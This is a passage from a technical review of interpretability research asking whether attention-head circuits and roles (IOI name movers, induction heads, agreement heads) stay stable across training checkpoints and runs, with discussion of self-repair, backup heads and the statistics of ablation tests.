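The number of heads also changed within a single run. He and colleagues compared successive checkpoints at which accuracy was at least 90% and differed by less than two percentage points. In 106 of 161 cases, the smallest sufficient set of heads changed size.

A small change can cause such a jump. If the best single head succeeds on 90.5% of pairs at one checkpoint and 89.5% at the next, the count goes from one head to two. He et al. found a real example in a model with the GPT-2 small architecture. At five checkpoints, the best pair of heads had success rates of 95.8%, 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and 96.3%. With a threshold of 95%, the smallest sufficient set had 2, 3, 3, 3 and 2 heads.

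The figure of 106 also includes any change at the 80%, 90% or 95% threshold. At 90% alone, the size changed in 66 cases, or 41%. The head with the largest average effect changed in only 21, or 13%. These numbers suggest that the circuit's balance shifts often but its leading head changes much less often. Some of the changes in size may also come from the search.

Threshold effects can't explain all of these changes. In the original run of Pythia 160M, IOI accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onward. Over the same period, the best single head's success rate fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest set changed size twelve times, ranging from one head to five. Some of those size changes may be minor threshold crossings, but the 64-point fall is a large change in how the model distributes the task among its heads.

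Small samples make the problem worse. He and colleagues tested false claims that one fewer head would be enough. Estimates from 100 prompt pairs supported these claims 12% of the time, or 38% when the true success rate was within two points of the threshold. Tigges and colleagues found their circuits using 70 IOI prompts and a cutoff of 80% of the model's performance, so some of the fluctuation in circuit size they report may have the same cause.

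### The same algorithm or a new mechanism?

In the original Pythia 160M run, Tigges and colleagues found a stable algorithm for IOI, while He and colleagues found a circuit that kept changing size. These findings can both be true because the two groups measured different things. Suppose one S-inhibition head accounts for 90% of the effect on the name movers, and five such heads later account for 18% each. The ratio for this step stays at 90% because it adds up all heads of one type, but researchers must swap more heads to change the answer.

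A sufficient set can also leave out heads that take part in the task. In GPT-2 small, the smallest sufficient set is L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10, all of which the original study of IOI in that model classified as S-inhibition heads. Swapping their outputs changes the answer because the name movers respond to them, so the name movers take part in the task even though they are outside the set. A run in which one head is sufficient could therefore use the same three steps as a run that needs five, but He and colleagues did not test for those steps.

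Whether an algorithm persists also depends on how specific its description is. Yao and colleagues start from three things that any solution to agreement must do: recognize the subject's number, carry it to the end of the sentence, and choose a verb form. A model that succeeds at the task will almost certainly fit this description, so we learn little from its persistence. The IOI algorithm is more specific. A model could solve that task without S-inhibition heads, for instance by promoting both names and then suppressing the repeated one, so the finding that these heads remain important is informative.

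In Pythia 1B, the agreement circuit changed in its details. L15H7 is in the last layer, so its output goes almost directly to the prediction. The output of L13H7 passes through later MLPs, where Yao and colleagues identified eight neurons that respond to the subject's number. Three of them promote the right verb and five work against it. L13H7 also came to read more from the preposition, which contributed about an eighth as much as the subject at step 18,000 and about half as much by the end. Since only heads move information between positions, an earlier head must first have carried the subject's number to the preposition.

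These changes go beyond replacing one head with an equivalent one. The agreement circuit can be described as running the same algorithm with different heads only if the description leaves out the route that the information takes and what later neurons do with it. The evidence for a stable IOI algorithm is also incomplete, because Tigges and colleagues' ratios compare heads only with other heads. The MLPs could have taken on new steps without changing those ratios.

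## Does a head have a stable category?

Labels such as "induction head" and "name mover" suggest that heads belong to stable kinds, so that a researcher can classify a head once and rely on the label afterwards. This would follow from five premises:

1. A head has one main role at a time.
2. Different tests agree on what the role is.
3. The role belongs to the head itself and not to its place among other heads.
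4. Measured changes of role are larger than the measurement error.
5. A head that has acquired a role keeps it.

Few researchers would defend all five, but anyone who labels heads with one test at one checkpoint and then applies those labels to other text or checkpoints needs most of them to hold.

### One main role per head

Some heads seem to have a single job. A current-token head, for example, attends almost entirely to its own position. Wang and colleagues found exactly one in each of the four training runs of their small model.

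Such heads may be rare in larger models. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer to break the combined outputs of its 12 heads into features. Many features respond to one recognizable pattern, such as "the next token is 'board' by induction". Each feature is a direction made up of 12 slices, one per head, and a head's share of the feature is

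length of its slice / total length of all 12 slices

For each head, researchers read the ten features in which it had the largest share. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so the researchers estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks.

They checked one case without the autoencoder. Head 2 of layer 10 had features for copying digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and for completing web addresses after "pic.twitter.com/". On artificial text for each task, ablating this head raised the loss more than ablating any other head in the layer.

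The 90% figure is rough because the researchers judged by eye whether features were related, and they warn that they may have missed single-purpose heads whose common theme was too abstract to notice. A defender of the premise can also reply that the premise concerns a head's *main* role. The shares show which head writes a feature, not how much the feature lowers the loss, so a head with ten unrelated features might still lower the loss mostly through one of them. Weighting each feature by its effect on the loss would test this reply. Even if the reply fails, a head could have a stable list of jobs instead of a single one.

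### Agreement between tests

Different tests agree in clear cases. In Wang and colleagues' model, attention patterns, learning-coefficient curves and susceptibilities all distinguish the same two induction heads from the other heads in their layer.

But the result can depend on the test text. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, and Kissane and colleagues measured both on random sequences with repeats of different lengths. When only one token before the target repeated, head 5 scored about 0.7 and head 1 less than 0.3. When two or more tokens repeated, head 1 rose above 0.7. The researchers then took real passages with long repeats and changed one earlier token, so that only the last token still matched. Head 1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5 still scored 0.43.

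Head 1 therefore does induction mainly after longer matches. Such a head would score high on Yin and Steinhardt's test, which repeats 50 tokens in order, and much lower on Xu's, which repeats a single token. If a head moved from short matches to long ones during training, its score on Xu's test could fall as if it were losing induction, while its score on Yin and Steinhardt's test might not change.

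### Self-repair

Ablation can give different results from other tests because the rest of the model reacts to the ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and so might be expected to encourage backups.

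The best-known case is the two-name task in GPT-2 small, where three name-mover heads write the correct name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the correct name's lead, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups too does 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' individual effects added together.

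Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same thing in ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If replacing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Pythia 1B, tested on a million tokens, and several other models partly compensated for the loss of many later heads. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

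Some of this repair requires no other head or neuron to do anything new. Before computing the logits, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling enlarges whatever is left. If r is the old size divided by the new one, then

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 10, r is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda give around 30% as a rough indication of how much rescaling contributes, but they describe this in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of self-repair.

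Other heads also contribute to self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied heads that lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict. Removing the name movers leaves these heads with less to suppress. The paper attributes 39% of the self-repair in the two-name task to two of them.

Rushing and Nanda partly defend ablation. They argue that finding a circuit only requires knowing whether a head matters, and that a few heads matter so much more than the rest that partial repair rarely hides them. Their defense applies less well to studies of training, which compare the *size* of an effect at different checkpoints. If self-repair grows during training, a head's measured importance can fall while its own contribution stays the same.

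Backups are also hard to find in an intact model. Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head on any test that examines heads one at a time. Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and ranks heads by how much larger the effect is when the name movers are removed. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Part of this success is to be expected, because the original researchers had identified the backups in a similar way.

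As a control, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage. The ranking of the backups was then no better than chance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for an image model, using replacements of the same size as the original output but unrelated to its content. In both studies, compensation depended on what the researchers removed, not just on how much they disturbed the model.

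### The head or its place among others

The best reason to regard a role as the head's own is that the head's weights determine what it does with any given input. But those inputs come from the rest of the model, so the role also depends on other components. For example, the second-layer heads that Singh and colleagues studied became part of a new strategy without any important change in their own computation.

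Backup heads raise the same problem. Rushing and Nanda found that the backups sometimes move names in ordinary text. When they gave the backups the version of the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups moved names in the two-name task as well. The two groups seem to have the same ability, and which of them uses it depends on what earlier heads have already done. This may not apply to every type of head. Rushing and Nanda have the impression, which they call anecdotal, that other components don't compensate for previous-token and induction heads.

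One could reply that a head's category should describe what it *would* do in each situation. A dormant backup would then be a name mover all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide some support for this view. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the judgment. The researchers changed this signal gradually and measured the contribution E of later components, which followed a straight line:

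E = b + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is halfway between its values for a true and a false statement, and −1 when the signal comes from the opposite statement. Each component has a fixed b and γ, though b can differ between true and false statements. Suppose b is 1 and γ is −1.5. The component then contributes −0.5 in the intact model and +1 when λ is 0. It follows the same rule in both cases, but someone who saw only these two values might conclude that it had switched on to help.

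Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative, which produces compensation. In the two-name task, seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule, all with negative slopes. This evidence does not fully support Ahmad and colleagues' conclusion that self-repair has a single explanation. They mostly studied neurons, which they selected for promoting or suppressing words for "true" and "false". The noisy repair in ordinary text could have several causes.

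Their results also support the other side of the argument. The size of the slope correlated with how closely the earlier neuron's output direction matched the weights the later component uses to read the stream (rank correlation 0.55 to 0.82). This match depends on both components, so training could change a head's slope by changing only the component before it.

### Changes and measurement error

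The case for treating the largest changes as real is strong. Xu measured how high the induction ratio gets by chance, by replacing the induction target with a random position 500 times at each of five Pythia 1B checkpoints:

| Step | 99th percentile by chance | Highest by chance | Highest real ratio | Heads above the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 7 | 125 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 1.9 | 256 | 178 | 33 |
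| 20,000 | 2.1 | 74 | 192 | 33 |
| 80,000 | 1.5 | 768 | 152 | 43 |
| 143,000 | 2.0 | 482 | 182 | 33 |

The 99th percentile of the chance values hardly changed, so the drop Xu saw in OLMoE, where an induction head's ratio fell from 165 to 3, is far outside the usual range of chance. The highest chance values are much less stable. Xu attributes them to heads that concentrate on one position, which the random choice occasionally selects.

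The table also shows that, at the end of training, 33 of the 128 heads favor the induction target more than chance would explain, but only three pass Xu's usual cutoff of 50. The turnover Xu reports is therefore among the strongest heads. Xu reports overlaps only for cutoffs from 30 to 100, so a larger group with a weak preference could be more or less stable.

A chance baseline also can't show how much a ratio would vary with a new batch of test sequences, which we need to know to compare two checkpoints. In *From Copying to Composition*, changing only the questions altered the list of heads.

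For claims with a threshold, He and colleagues calculated how much testing is necessary. Suppose τ is the success rate that a set of heads must exceed to count as sufficient, and p is its true success rate. At an error rate α, a method that is sure to confirm a true claim needs on average at least

N = ln(1/α) / D, where D = p ln(p/τ) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − τ)]

With τ at 90% and α at 5%, this gives about 180 trials if the true rate is 95%, 1,300 if it is 92% and 5,200 if it is 91%. Halving the distance between the true rate and the threshold means the test needs about four times as many trials. A study that tests every checkpoint on 100 prompts can establish large changes but not small ones.

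Searching for the best set of heads makes errors more likely, because the search favors sets whose estimates happen to be too high. In He and colleagues' study, 855 claims that one fewer head would be enough were false. The search's own estimates, based on 256 pairs of prompts, supported 151 of them. With 2,000 prompts, estimates still supported 15% of the claims that were false by at most two percentage points.

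### Whether heads keep their roles

Xu found almost no sign of attention-sink heads losing that role, which is the best evidence for permanent categories. The clearest evidence against permanence comes from induction heads, since some of the strongest lost the induction pattern in two of Xu's three models. The main agreement head also changed in most of Yao and colleagues' runs.

A head may seem to have lost its role only because the test no longer activates it. This is a realistic possibility for induction, because head 1 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small almost stops doing induction when the match is short. It is less plausible for agreement, where the leading head lost its effect on the same sentences that had first revealed it. So heads do not always keep a stable category, even if some apparent losses turn out to be errors.

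### Types that recur across runs

A weaker claim is that training reliably produces the same *types* of heads, regardless of which heads belong to each type. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways heads in two models can correspond: they can do the same thing, be at a similar depth, develop at a similar time, connect to other components in the same way, or lie in a similar region of weight space. Trott treats doing the same thing as the minimum and the others as additional evidence.

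Trott measured when and in which layers previous-token heads form, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. At every size, the strongest previous-token attention rose around step 1,000. The attention curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier and reached higher peaks. Depth was much less consistent. In the 14M model, for example, the heads appeared in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

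The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. Trott also took the highest score in the model at each checkpoint, so the curves can't show whether the same head kept the role. Finally, Trott measured attention but didn't test what the heads contribute.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* reports a broader comparison of 26 designs, with 50 training runs for each smaller design and five for each one the size of GPT-2 small. The researchers matched each head in one run to the head in the same layer of another run whose attention was most similar, measured by cosine similarity, and averaged these best scores over all the other runs. In one eight-layer model, the average was about 1.0 in the most stable layer and 0.70 in the least stable, which was near the middle. Using AdamW, a version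 of the Adam optimizer that also steadily shrinks the weights, made heads in the deeper models more alike across runs but barely changed how well the models predicted text.

Scores also fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, partly because the measure itself depends on prompt length. For example, an attention sink and a previous-token head both attend to the first token from positions 1 and 2 and differ everywhere else, so their similarity on a prompt of n tokens is 2/n. That is 0.4 for 5 tokens and 0.04 for 50, although the heads are equally different in both cases. The method also allows several heads to match the same partner, so a high average doesn't mean that two runs contain the same set of heads.

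Such scores are easier to interpret alongside scores for unrelated models. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how much attention each token in a text receives from a whole model. Pythia models that differ only in their seed agree at 0.82, while models from different laboratories, with different data and tokenizers, agree at 0.76. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the seed comparison used longer texts, but much of the agreement between seeds seems to come from what language models have in common.

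The claim about types would be wrong if a model from one run performed induction as well as those from comparable runs, but none of its heads passed the prefix-matching and copying tests on any text. Şahin and colleagues came close to such a case with penalized models that copied by attending one position away from the usual target. They had to penalize the usual pattern to get this result, so it shows that models can avoid the type but not that they do so in ordinary training.

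### Functions that outlast heads

Another claim is that a function persists while the heads that perform it change. Evidence from the two-name task supports this, and backup heads help explain it, because a model with several capable heads can switch from one to another without interrupting the function.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* reports that the residual stream was more similar across training runs than the heads that write to it, which might explain why models with different heads behave alike. But the paper uses a different kind of similarity score for each, so the size of the gap means little.

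Testing the claim requires describing the function in more detail than the behavior. For the two-name task, the claim would fail if a later checkpoint still chose the right name but swapping the outputs of all the S-inhibition heads no longer affected the choice. It would also fail if performance regularly collapsed while one head was replacing another. Xu's induction results give reason for caution, because accuracy on the test sequences fell by more than half while the heads changed.

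### Curves instead of snapshots

The last claim is that a head can be classified better by its whole developmental curve than by its final state. Wang and colleagues' clusters carried over to most heads in other runs, and a curve can reveal an earlier role that a final test misses. For example, two heads may both be attention sinks at the end of training even though one of them used to do induction.

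This doesn't yet show that the history is useful beyond describing the past. Wang and colleagues' types came from tests on finished models, so agreement with those types can't show that curves are better than final tests. Ji and colleagues' results for Pythia 1B are also discouraging, because most of each head's curvature curve followed a trend common to the whole model.

A fair test would compare heads that have the same final scores but different curves. The curves would be a better basis for classification than the final scores if they predicted differences in how these heads respond to new kinds of text, ablation or further training; otherwise, the claim would be wrong.
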